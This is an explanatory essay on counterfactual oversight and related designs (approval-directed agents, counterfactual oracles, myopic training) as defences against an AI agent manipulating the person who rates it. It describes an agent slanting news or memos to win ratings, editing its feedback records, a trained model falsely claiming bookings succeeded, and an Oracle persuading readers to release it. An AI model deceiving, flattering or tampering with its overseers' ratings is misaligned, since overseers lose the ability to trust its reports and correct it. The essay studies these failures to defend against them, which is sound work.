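# Counterfactual oversight as a defense against manipulating the approving overseer

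## How an agent that seeks approval can sway the person who approves

Counterfactual oversight is a proposed way of supervising an artificial agent with very few human ratings. The agent chooses each action by predicting how a person would rate it, but the person rates only a small random share of the actions, often long after the agent has taken them. The proposal is meant to address the worry that any agent seeking approval can earn a good rating either by acting well or by influencing the person who gives it. If nobody is likely to review a given action, the agent may gain little from flattering the person who would rate it. How well this reasoning holds depends on the kind of influence.

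### An agent that acts on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described the underlying design in 2014, in the essay that appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer, a word that can cover any person or group whose approval an agent is supposed to earn. Arthur's estimate is the action's predicted approval. A review is an occasion on which the overseer actually examines and rates an action.

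The procedure doesn't require Hugh to review actions as Arthur takes them, so he can be elsewhere. In the simplest version, Arthur can use a system that assigns probabilities to ordinary sentences. For each action, Arthur asks the system how good Hugh would rate it, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. This hypothetical Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

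The more familiar design is a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to bring about a chosen outcome. A goal-directed chess player makes the moves it expects to win, whereas Arthur, the approval-seeking agent, makes the moves that Hugh, his overseer, would think good. Arthur therefore never plays a brilliant move whose point Hugh could never see, and the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able. In exchange, Christiano hoped for milder failures. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from its makers. If Hugh is merely apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur does slack work and Hugh soon notices, unless he has been approving of actions that conceal the problem.

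The agent's choices then depend heavily on how the overseer rates actions. In another example from the Arbital essay, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has a predicted approval of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0.999 to needless caution and still gives 0 to driving onto a failing bridge, waiting has the higher predicted approval. Arthur follows Hugh's ratings even when they are mistaken. Christiano granted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he fails to understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions.

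### Three ways to win approval without deserving it

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies, and a manager rates the agent's orders from 0 to 10. The agent has to buy 200 office chairs and has received two bids. If the manager looked carefully, they would give the cheaper bid a 7 and the more expensive one a 3, because its chairs are no better. The more expensive order could still get an 8 in at least three ways.

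The day before ordering, the assistant could fill the manager's news digest with stories about cheap chairs that collapsed. The manager is then already worried when the time comes to rate, and sincerely gives the more expensive chairs an 8. This is prior influence, a change in the overseer's beliefs, mood or standards that happens before the rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Over time, such a system may learn to make the user easier to please, or just more inclined to give high ratings.

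An agent can sway its overseer before an approval decision without anyone intending it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must confirm one agent request after another stop paying attention to what they confirm. A tired overseer may accept any rationale that reads fluently. If developers then train on those approvals as signs of success, the system can drift toward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue for this loop but do not measure it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the problem could be hard to spot because raters who work under the same conditions may share a state of mind and so make similar errors. Checking whether raters agree with one another will not remove those errors.

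In rating tampering, the assistant changes the recorded rating without changing the overseer's opinion. For example, an assistant with write access to the ratings spreadsheet changes a 3 to an 8. Uesato and his co-authors use the simpler example of a button that raises the agent's feedback score. *REALab* (2020), which concerns a test environment for agents that can corrupt their own feedback, compares permanently replacing the rating mechanism so that it always returns the maximum with trying to shift a user's average rating by directing their attention. Replacing the mechanism is easier to guard against in advance, but it is also more attractive to any process that searches for high ratings.

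The assistant also sends a memo with the order, which emphasizes the chairs' ten-year warranty and leaves out the other bid. The manager had no view about chairs beforehand and forms one from the memo. This is persuasion in the review, in which the agent wins the rating through the content of the action or explanation that the overseer is examining.

A close analogue has occurred in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool always failed, but the users could not see this, and they tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had gone through. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on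 as if it had never called the tool.

Older terms classify these cases differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the function that computes an agent's reward from tampering with the information that function receives. The first category includes interference with the human feedback that trains the function, so it would probably cover both the edited spreadsheet and the slanted digest. The memo that hides a bid resembles tampering with information, unless it only plays on the manager's known weakness for warranties. In that case it is closer to what the paper calls gaming, which it leaves out of its analysis. Williams and colleagues likewise prefer "feedback gaming" for their booking model and keep "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person. For judging a defense that works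 through the timing and frequency of reviews, it seems more useful to ask when the influence happens and whether it passes through the overseer's mind. Locking the spreadsheet, for example, stops the edit but not the slanted digest. The categories can still overlap, since a memo that wins today's rating may also loosen the manager's standards for next week's order and so count as prior influence on that order.

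### Why flattery needs no plan

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ordinary training can produce it even if the assistant never reasons about the manager or decides that praise will be rewarded.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze it in two stages. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. From these choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. In the ideal case the result has a simple form:

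new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model starts out equally likely to agree or to correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 times in 100, the usual scoring rule scores it about 0.41 higher. The trained model then agrees 60 percent of the time with β at 1, and 88 percent of the time with β at 5. Training can thus turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, without the model needing to represent a rater or want anything from one. If raters reliably favor correction, training makes the model more likely to correct the user.

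The booking model learned in a similarly blind way. Williams and colleagues started from a model with safety training, had it produce conversations, and trained it toward the ones users rated best and away from the worst. New behavior came only from random variation in the model's answers, yet harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. When the researchers gave trained models a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning looked strategic, but mostly the models justified whatever the training had rewarded.

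An obvious remedy for manipulation is to make the agent short-sighted. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximize its present reward plus a discounted sum of later ones, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. A myopic agent has γ = 0 and optimizes only the rating of its present action. Suppose the digest of collapsing chairs is rated half a point below a useful digest but raises the rating of the next day's order from the honest 7 to an 8. At γ = 0.9, the slanted digest loses 0.5 now and gains 0.9 from the later rating, so it increases the total reward. For a myopic agent, only the lost half point counts. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) makes the general point that when individual actions are rated, an action may still change what the user likes later, but training does not select for that change because it adds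 nothing to the action's reward.

Myopic training does not stop the assistant from using the memo to sway its rater, because the assistant writes the memo and receives the rating for it in a single step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on myopic training, distinguishes multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are jointly necessary to win an undeserved reward, from single-step reward hacking. It puts sycophancy in the single-step class, which its method cannot solve. A myopic agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

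Myopia does not rule out tampering either. In the model that Uesato and colleagues use, the rating an agent observes is the overseer's true approval of the action plus whatever the action adds by corrupting the record. A myopic learner maximizes this sum. If the more expensive order has a true approval of 3 and includes an edit to the record worth 5 points, its observed rating is 8, against 7 for the honest order, and the learner settles on the order with the edit. The same applies to prior influence that fits in one step, where a single action changes the overseer's mind before the overseer rates it.

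It is less clear than the basic account implies how much of the sycophancy in current models comes from ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had trained on raw text and then on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction or resistance, since users are sometimes right. In three datasets of human choices, they found a weak overall preference for the more validating answer, often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

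These findings do not change how RLHF amplifies a bias toward flattery, but they suggest that the bias is often small and that models also learn flattery by imitating example answers. A defense based on reviews can change when and how often people review a model's actions, but this does not remove the second source, because a habit learned from examples does not depend on anyone's approval. Good ratings might still train the habit away.

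### Rare review and late review

In counterfactual oversight, the agent chooses every action by predicted approval, but the overseer reviews only a small random share of actions, so each has a low review probability *p*. This rare review is easy to confuse with late review, in which the overseer waits, perhaps for months, before rating the selected actions. Late review can lead to a hindsight rating, which the overseer gives after seeing an action's real or simulated consequences. Counterfactual oversight combines rare and late review, but either can be used without the other. The manager could rate every order a year after delivery, or one order in a hundred on the day it goes out.

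Rarity and lateness also affect the chairs example differently. If the manager reviews the order a year later, the worry that the digest planted may have faded, and the manager will know whether the chairs held up, but the spreadsheet will have been open to editing for a year. If reviews are rare, the manager will probably never read the memo, but an assistant that acts on predicted approval still predicts what the manager would say after reading it. Both features also limit useful feedback. At *p* = 1/100, an assistant that places 500 orders a year can expect five ratings, and if the manager waits a year to give them, they describe last year's purchasing. This leaves open which of prior influence, rating tampering and persuasion in the review each feature prevents, and how much feedback the overseer gives up for each.

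## How an agent can act on a review that seldom takes place

To act on predicted approval, the purchasing agent needs a rule for handling a review that probably won't happen. Christiano gave one, counterfactual oversight, in *Human in counterfactual loop*. He added it to three more familiar kinds of supervision, in which a machine runs unsupervised, does only what a person tells it, or acts alone while a person watches and may override it.

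### Tossing the coin

For the purchasing agent and its manager, the procedure has four steps:

1. The agent has an order to decide and tosses a biased coin. In Christiano's example, heads has a probability of 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000.
2. On heads, the agent sends the manager the relevant context and the manager gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. On tails, it sends nothing.
3. On heads and tails alike, the agent predicts what feedback the manager would eventually give if the coin came up heads.
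4. The agent uses this prediction in its decision as though the manager had really given that feedback.

So even when the coin lands heads, the manager's real answer doesn't decide the order, because it may take a week to arrive and the agent has to buy today. The consultation gives the agent a real event to predict and an answer to learn from afterwards. At a review rate of 0.001 percent, an agent that places 500 orders a year would face a review about once in 200 years, so a rate this low only suits large fleets. If 10,000 machines each make 100 decisions a day, the same rate produces about ten reviews a day.

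If the agent can't foresee the coin, it only has to predict what the manager will say if the coin lands heads. Despite the word "counterfactual", it doesn't have to imagine a world that doesn't exist, because as far as it knows, heads is still possible. This is an ordinary conditional prediction, like a forecast of tomorrow's traffic if it rains. It may be easier than the traffic forecast, since rain tends to come with other changes, while the coin has no connection with the chairs, the bids or the manager's mood. Past reviews are therefore a fair sample of what the manager says about such orders.

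A predictable review schedule would undermine this. If the company reviews every hundredth order, an agent working on order 57 knows that nobody will review it. To imagine a review anyway, the agent has to imagine that something unusual has happened, perhaps that the manager has become suspicious. It might then predict the ratings of a suspicious manager.

How well the agent decides now depends on how well it predicts. Christiano saw no guarantee that predictors would be good enough for every system people build, but noted that they never need more than human ability. An agent with a weak predictor may make mistakes that a person on the spot would catch, but not because its preferences differ from that person's. Christiano received a $50,000 grant to study the idea. The project summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists two problems: how to avoid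 harm from wrong predictions about the operator, and how to let a person oversee work that is too complex to understand unaided.

### Scoring a few actions

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a training procedure. A learning algorithm proposes an action, and the system usually takes it. With small probability, the system instead sends a description of the action to the overseer, who scores it between −1 and 1, with help from other AI systems where necessary. Training pushes the learner toward the actions that score highest when the overseer reviews them.

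The detailed version adds a second learner. The system carries out 99 percent of proposed actions immediately and passes the remaining 1 percent to this learner, which can challenge them. If it raises no challenge, the system takes the action and the overseer never hears about it. If it raises one, the overseer scores both the proposal and the challenge at plus or minus 1. The system then drops the proposal and asks for a new action.

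The system never carries out a proposal that the overseer has scored, so the overseer judges a description of the action without seeing its outcome. Reviews are rare, but they aren't delayed until an outcome is known. The system also leaves unscored proposals out of the labelled training data instead of counting them as zeros, so the learners choose as if a score were certain to follow.

### Why the agent can't save its good behavior for reviews

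If the agent could tell which orders the manager will review, it might buy carefully on those and carelessly on the rest. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes picking the cases for review only after the agent has acted. In ordinary supervised learning, developers collect and label examples, train a system on them, and then put it to use. The examples may go out of date or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in real use, so developers can keep collecting new ones and make them as similar as possible to the real cases. Counterfactual oversight takes this as far as possible, because its training examples are a random sample of the real cases.

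Let *x* be everything the agent knows when it chooses an action *a*. If the random draw is independent of both, then

P(*x*, *a* | reviewed) = P(*x*, *a* | not reviewed)

Any combination of situation and action is as common among reviewed cases as among unreviewed ones. The two groups can differ by luck in a small sample, but the agent has no difference to exploit when it chooses. Christiano called this a formal guarantee that a learner that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others. The guarantee holds only if the learner can't predict which cases will be reviewed. In the coin procedure, the toss comes before the decision, which works just as well if the agent can't see the result. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this.

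The challenge step in the detailed procedure weakens the guarantee somewhat. The 1 percent draw is random, but the overseer sees only the proposals that the second learner singled out, and these may not be typical.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connected the scheme to Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", a system that answers questions. Some of its answers undergo "erasure", which Dai explained as simply meaning that the current round has become a training round. The system is meant to minimize its error in the current round, conditional on that round being selected for training.

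Picking cases beforehand gives a weaker result, even if developers do it every day. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano considered a system that trains each morning on cases from previous days and then works without review until the next morning. If a calendar is visible in a case, the system might be able to tell that it isn't a training case. The training doesn't determine how the system behaves when it can tell the difference.

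Recent models can often tell evaluation from real use, depending on where the test cases come from. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers replayed real ChatGPT conversations, replacing the old model's last answer with one from a new model. Then they asked models to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the replayed ones as evaluation. For traditional tests, most of them artificial, the figure was almost 100 percent.

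Replays are harder to make when an agent uses tools, because the researchers also have to imitate what the tools return. At first, OpenAI's imitations won only 11.6 percent of the time against a discriminator trying to tell them from real runs. With access to the original run, the code repository and past tool responses, the imitating model reached 49.5 percent, close to chance. Counterfactual oversight requires no imitation because the reviewed case is real. The OpenAI figures therefore support Christiano's choice of real cases over constructed ones, although they don't test his random draw.

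The guarantee is only that the agent behaves the same way in reviewed and unreviewed cases. If the purchasing agent slants every memo, it slants the reviewed ones too, and the ratings will be high if those memos fool the manager.

### Why the review probability cancels

The agent's objective under counterfactual oversight is to choose

the action *a* that maximizes E[rating | *a*, reviewed]

where E stands for the expected value, and everything after the bar is taken as given. This quantity is the action's predicted approval; call it *q*(*a*). The review probability *p* doesn't appear in it.

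One might think that *p* comes back in if the agent earns a reward only when someone really reviews it. Suppose unreviewed actions earn nothing. Then

expected reward of *a* = *p* × *q*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *q*(*a*)

If *p* is the same positive number for every action, multiplying each *q*(*a*) by *p* doesn't change the order of the actions, so the best action is the same for every *p* above zero. This also holds if unreviewed actions earn some fixed amount, since that adds the same number to every option.

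In the chairs example, the cheaper order with an honest memo gets a 7 and the more expensive order with a slanted memo gets an 8. If the manager reviews everything, the agent compares 8 with 7. If the chance of review is 1 percent, it compares 0.08 with 0.07, and if the chance is 0.001 percent, it compares 0.00008 with 0.00007. An agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the slanted memo in all three cases, because the manager is equally likely to read either memo.

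Making reviews rare therefore does not by itself weaken flattery, nor does it deter a far-sighted agent from slanting a news digest. When the manager rated every action, the slanted digest lost the agent half a point and gained it 0.9 points through the next order. At *p* = 1/100, it loses 0.005 points and gains 0.009 on average, which is still a net gain.

Experimental economists use the same cancellation when they have people make many choices and pay them for only one, picked at random. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that this is essentially the only payment rule that always makes honest choices worthwhile, assuming only that people never choose a gamble when a plainly better one is available. But real participants may take less care as the number of choices grows, since thinking about each choice takes effort whether or not they are paid for it.

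### When the review probability does matter

That effort works like a second reward, negative in this case, which arrives at every step regardless of reviews. If *s*(*a*) is the second reward for an action, the agent now maximizes

*p* × *q*(*a*) + *s*(*a*)

As *p* falls, the rating loses weight and *s*(*a*) does not. The agent prefers a flattering action *f* to an honest action *h* only if

*p* × [*q*(*f*) − *q*(*h*)] > *s*(*h*) − *s*(*f*)

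Suppose the slanted memo takes extra computing time, for which the company deducts 0.05 points on every order. The memo still gains 1 point if the manager reviews it. At *p* = 1/10 its expected gain is 0.1, which is more than the deduction, so the agent writes it. At *p* = 1/100 the expected gain is only 0.01, so the rarity of review deters flattery and the agent writes the honest memo.

Unfortunately, rare review can deter good work in the same way. Suppose the company instead gives a bonus of 0.05 points for speed. The agent can earn it by buying the first chairs it finds, which the manager would rate 3, or it can forgo the bonus and compare bids to find chairs the manager would rate 7. At *p* = 1/10, comparing bids adds 0.4 points to the expected rating. At *p* = 1/100, it adds only 0.04, so the agent buys the first chairs it finds. The company could correct for this by dividing each rating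 by *p*, so that a 7 counts as 700 when *p* = 1/100, but that would make training noisier and restore the full incentive to flatter.

The probability of review also doesn't cancel if the agent can influence it. Suppose unreviewed actions score 0. If reviewed actions score between −1 and 1, the agent gains by making bad orders inconspicuous. If they score from 0 to 10, it gains by attracting reviews to orders that would rate well. Christiano's objective avoids both problems by conditioning on review, so it depends only on how an action would score if reviewed.

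Giving no reward for unreviewed actions is also only one way to set up the problem. Research on monitored Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of agents that can't always see their reward, uses another. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), the agent maximizes the sum of the reward from its environment, seen or unseen, and a separate monitoring reward, with later steps discounted. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the best course is to walk to a goal without switching the monitor on, because the agent receives the reward there anyway. If unreviewed orders also count in full, the agent maximizes *q*(*a*) + *s*(*a*), and rarer reviews make *q*(*a*) harder to learn but don't give the speed bonus more weight.

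### What rare reviews buy

The cancellation assumes that the manager's rating of an order doesn't depend on how many others there are to review. In practice a less busy manager may judge better, which would change *q*(*a*). This seems to be the main way that rarity could reduce flattery. An overseer with one hour a day to review 1,000 decisions has 3.6 seconds for each. If only 1 in 100 is reviewed (*p* = 1/100), they have about six minutes for each review. Christiano expected overseers to spend minutes or hours on a decision that the machine had made in seconds, and one person could oversee many machines. With so much time available, a group could take the overseer's place, and Christiano mentioned a democracy as one possibility.

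Coding agents commonly work under the opposite arrangement, asking users for permission again and again. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. To see how closely people read them, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for user approval. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

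More information also helps overseers reject unsafe requests. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24.2 percent when they saw the most informative display. Most of the improvement came from additional facts rather than a better layout. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. The experiment supports rare review only indirectly, because it varied what people saw and not how often they had to decide. But an overseer who has six minutes rather than four seconds can take in more facts.

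Christiano proposed a more direct test. Researchers would record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length, and check whether the machine or a person deciding on the spot had better predicted their conclusion. If the machine did better, its predictions of careful judgment would be a better guide than a person's hurried judgment.

Rare reviews also give the agent fewer chances to influence its overseer. A purchasing agent that asks permission for each of its 500 orders a year has 500 chances to influence the manager's mood and expectations, compared with about five if orders are reviewed with probability *p* = 1/100. But this only limits influence through the reviews. If the agent also writes the manager's morning news digest, it can still influence the manager every day.

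### Why the probability never reaches zero

The best action doesn't depend on *p* as long as *p* is above zero. The proof fails at exactly zero, because every action then has an expected reward of zero and "given a review" describes an event that never occurs. So it doesn't show that the company could do without reviews entirely. Christiano thought that a sufficiently capable predictor might manage without real reviews by predicting what a person would say if trained for the job. He gave two reasons to keep *p* above zero for less capable predictors.

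One reason to hold reviews more often is to keep the overseer in practice. A person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. Christiano considered this a weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. Someone who oversees thousands of machines can review a few decisions a day even if any particular machine is almost never reviewed.

The other reason is that the system needs training data, though a capable one may need very little, since it can draw on other things it knows. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out that the speaker would object to dropping them, without seeing a rated example of dropped boxes. A weaker system may have to consult its overseer regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers.

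How much current systems can infer without asking varies. *DRACULA* (2026) presents a dataset of the steps that users wanted an AI research assistant to take. Models could not fully predict the users' choices, and each user's earlier choices helped most in predicting them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar difficulty with a classifier that replaces the human approver for permission requests. The classifier resembles predicted approval, but without random human reviews. In tests on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

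Real reviews also check the agent's predictions, but directly only for actions it takes. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses a related problem in markets where forecasters predict the result of each option and a decision-maker then picks one. If the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, forecasters don't always have an incentive to be honest, because nobody finds out what the rejected options would have led to. A known remedy is to give every option some chance of being picked. Counterfactual oversight randomizes which of the agent's actions the overseer reviews, but not which actions the agent takes. If the purchasing agent wrongly predicts that the manager would give refurbished chairs a 2, it will never order them, and no review of its orders will directly test that prediction.

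## The case that the incentive to influence the overseer disappears

The argument that the gain from a slanted news digest can disappear altogether depends on how the agent compares its options. Making reviews rarer does not remove the gain. Christiano made the argument in a few sentences in 2014, and other researchers have since turned it into a scoring rule for forecasts and a training algorithm with a proof.

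### Comparing rows in one table

In the Arbital essay, Christiano contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that always takes the action it expects to bring the most total reward. Hugh rates some of the actions, and Arthur learns to predict the ratings he enters. Either learner, if clever enough, will realize that "reward" or "approval" means whatever a person will type in later. This gives AIXI a reason to control what the person types, but Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

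Hugh's ratings are like a table with one row for each action open to Arthur at a given moment. Arthur estimates the rating in each row and takes the action with the highest estimate. He doesn't consider how taking that action would change the ratings.

Suppose the manager would rate a useful news digest 7 and a slanted one 6.5, but the slanted digest also creates a mood that adds a point to every rating, including its own. An AIXI-like agent compares the ratings it would actually receive, 7 for the useful digest and 7.5 for the slanted one, so it sends the slanted one. An agent like Arthur compares the ratings the two digests would get from a manager in the same mood. If it expects the manager to be in an ordinary mood, the useful digest gets 7 and the slanted one 6.5. If for some reason it expects to send the slanted digest, the ratings are 8 and 7.5. Christiano noted that Arthur's estimates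 depend on predictions of his own behavior, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. In this example, those predictions change both ratings by the same amount, so the useful digest always rates higher.

Let *r*(*a*) be the rating that action *a* would get. The AIXI-like agent maximizes E[*r*(*a*) | it does *a*], while Arthur maximizes E[*r*(*a*)] under a single set of beliefs. The formula for predicted approval under counterfactual oversight, E[rating | *a*, reviewed], also conditions on the action. An agent that maximizes it therefore gets credit for any effect the action has on the manager before the review, however rare reviews are. Christiano's claim requires both that cases be drawn at random and that the rating that counts not depend on whether the agent has actually taken the action.

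Christiano thought the version in which Arthur learns approval purely from examples was much better than AIXI, but he would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. He also gave no procedure for training an agent to read the table as intended.

### An Oracle whose scored answers nobody reads

One way to make an output's score independent of its effects is to score the output only when it has had none. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) applied this to Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get its readers to release it, which brings the highest possible reward. If developers reward the Oracle in the ordinary way, it gives that answer. They could switch it off before anyone reads the answer, but then it would have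 no reason to write anything useful.

Their counterfactual Oracle avoids both problems by means of a random event *E*, called erasure, which has a small probability. If an erasure occurs, nobody ever reads the answer *o*. An automatic system waits until the true value of the quantity in question, *F*, is known, and then scores the answer. If no erasure occurs, the Oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it said. The reward is

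*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of *F*. A common example is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign.

The expected reward is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. The Oracle can't affect the first factor, so it cancels as the review probability did. With the squared-error rule, the second factor is

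E[−(*F* − *o*)² | *E*] = −Var(*F* | *E*) − (E(*F* | *E*) − *o*)²

Var(*F* | *E*) measures how widely *F* varies around its mean when an erasure occurs. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't change *F*, and Var(*F* | *E*) and E(*F* | *E*) are the same whatever the Oracle writes. The Oracle can only reduce the last term, which reaches zero when *o* = E(*F* | *E*). The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer. A message that would persuade its readers to open the box gets no reward if people read it and probably scores poorly if they don't. This assumes that the Oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer.

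Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If the forecast is published, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the Oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8. The Oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased rounds.

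The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. This is expected, because a network that correctly forecasts the unread profit *m* will be wrong by 0.3*m* once the forecast is published, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. A network trained on published forecasts would instead need a forecast *o* that satisfies *o* = 0.7*m* + 0.6*o*, so it would have to forecast 10.5 for a company with an unread profit of 6. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, since it matches what the forecaster believes given that it has made the forecast.

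The experiment shows that a system can learn from erased rounds alone, and what it loses by doing so. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because none of the answers available to the network would have released it, and it could not plan.

Fixed points become dangerous when there are several, because the Oracle can choose among them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an Oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the Oracle answers 0.1, investment and effort fall and 0.1 proves correct, but 0.9 would also prove correct if the Oracle gave that answer. An Oracle scored on published answers can therefore choose the founder's future while staying perfectly accurate. Erasure removes this choice, but Heitzig objects that it answers the wrong question, because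 "assuming I never learn this answer" is false once the founder has read the answer. He would have the Oracle report a set of values by a rule fixed in advance, so that people still react to the answer but the Oracle has nothing to choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes that forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

Heitzig's objection is serious for forecasts, since a company that expects a profit of 6 and makes 7.8 has planned badly. It is much weaker for ratings, because the manager wants the agent to buy chairs the manager would rate highly without the agent's interference. If the manager would normally rate the more expensive chairs a 3, but would rate them an 8 after a week of slanted news, the agent should act on the 3.

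The more important difference between the two designs is who does the scoring. A machine scores the Oracle by comparing a number with the facts, and it does so only when nobody reads the Oracle's answer. Under counterfactual oversight, the overseer rates the agent only when they read about its action. Christiano's concrete training procedure comes closest to an erasure, because a slanted digest selected for scoring never reaches the manager as news. But the manager still sees a description of the digest, and the Oracle's guarantee doesn't cover how that description influences them.

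Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second Oracle the same question after an erasure. The first Oracle may predict that people will read the second one's answer, in which case its best forecast includes that answer's effects. The company would make the same mistake if it let a copy of the assistant brief the manager about an order that has come up for review. Nothing the first assistant did would have reached the manager, but the rating would still depend on what an assistant told the manager.

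*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), written after a question from Christiano, describes an Oracle that no longer needs a reward. It can be a plain predictor that learns to predict its next observation from its past observations and a marker for erasure. The design works if, given the marker, the next observation has the same probability whatever the Oracle predicts. Developers can then run the predictor with and without the marker, and the difference between the two predictions measures how far a published answer would change the outcome. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the prediction, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

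*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the system to suppose that its output has no effect, which might seem simpler than using erasures. But it warns that if the supposition contradicts the system's training data, any probability could count as a valid answer. Real erasures avoid this problem because they sometimes occur.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further by trying to keep all consequences of a system's deployed answers out of its training. Developers would train a predictor on a fixed body of data and choose between versions of it using only that data. They could record the effects of its answers, but only as ordinary observations for a later training run. A predictor of the manager's ratings built this way should gain nothing by making the manager easier to predict. Bengio and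 colleagues prove that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both the share and the factor are small, but they have not measured either.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to determine whether a design leaves an incentive in place. Arrows show what affects what, squares mark the agent's decisions, and diamonds mark what it is trying to maximize. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. If every chain from that thing to the reward runs through the agent's later actions, the agent can gain from influencing it only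 by making it more informative.

With ordinary ratings, both of the manager's problems are causal chains from the agent's action to its reward. The slanted digest affects the manager's worries, which affect the rating, and the rating is the reward. The edit to the spreadsheet affects the record, which the agent also receives as reward. Locking the spreadsheet makes the second chain harder to use, but a capable enough agent may find a way around the lock. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for objectives that remove the chains, so that the agent gains nothing from slanting the digest or editing the spreadsheet, however capable it becomes.

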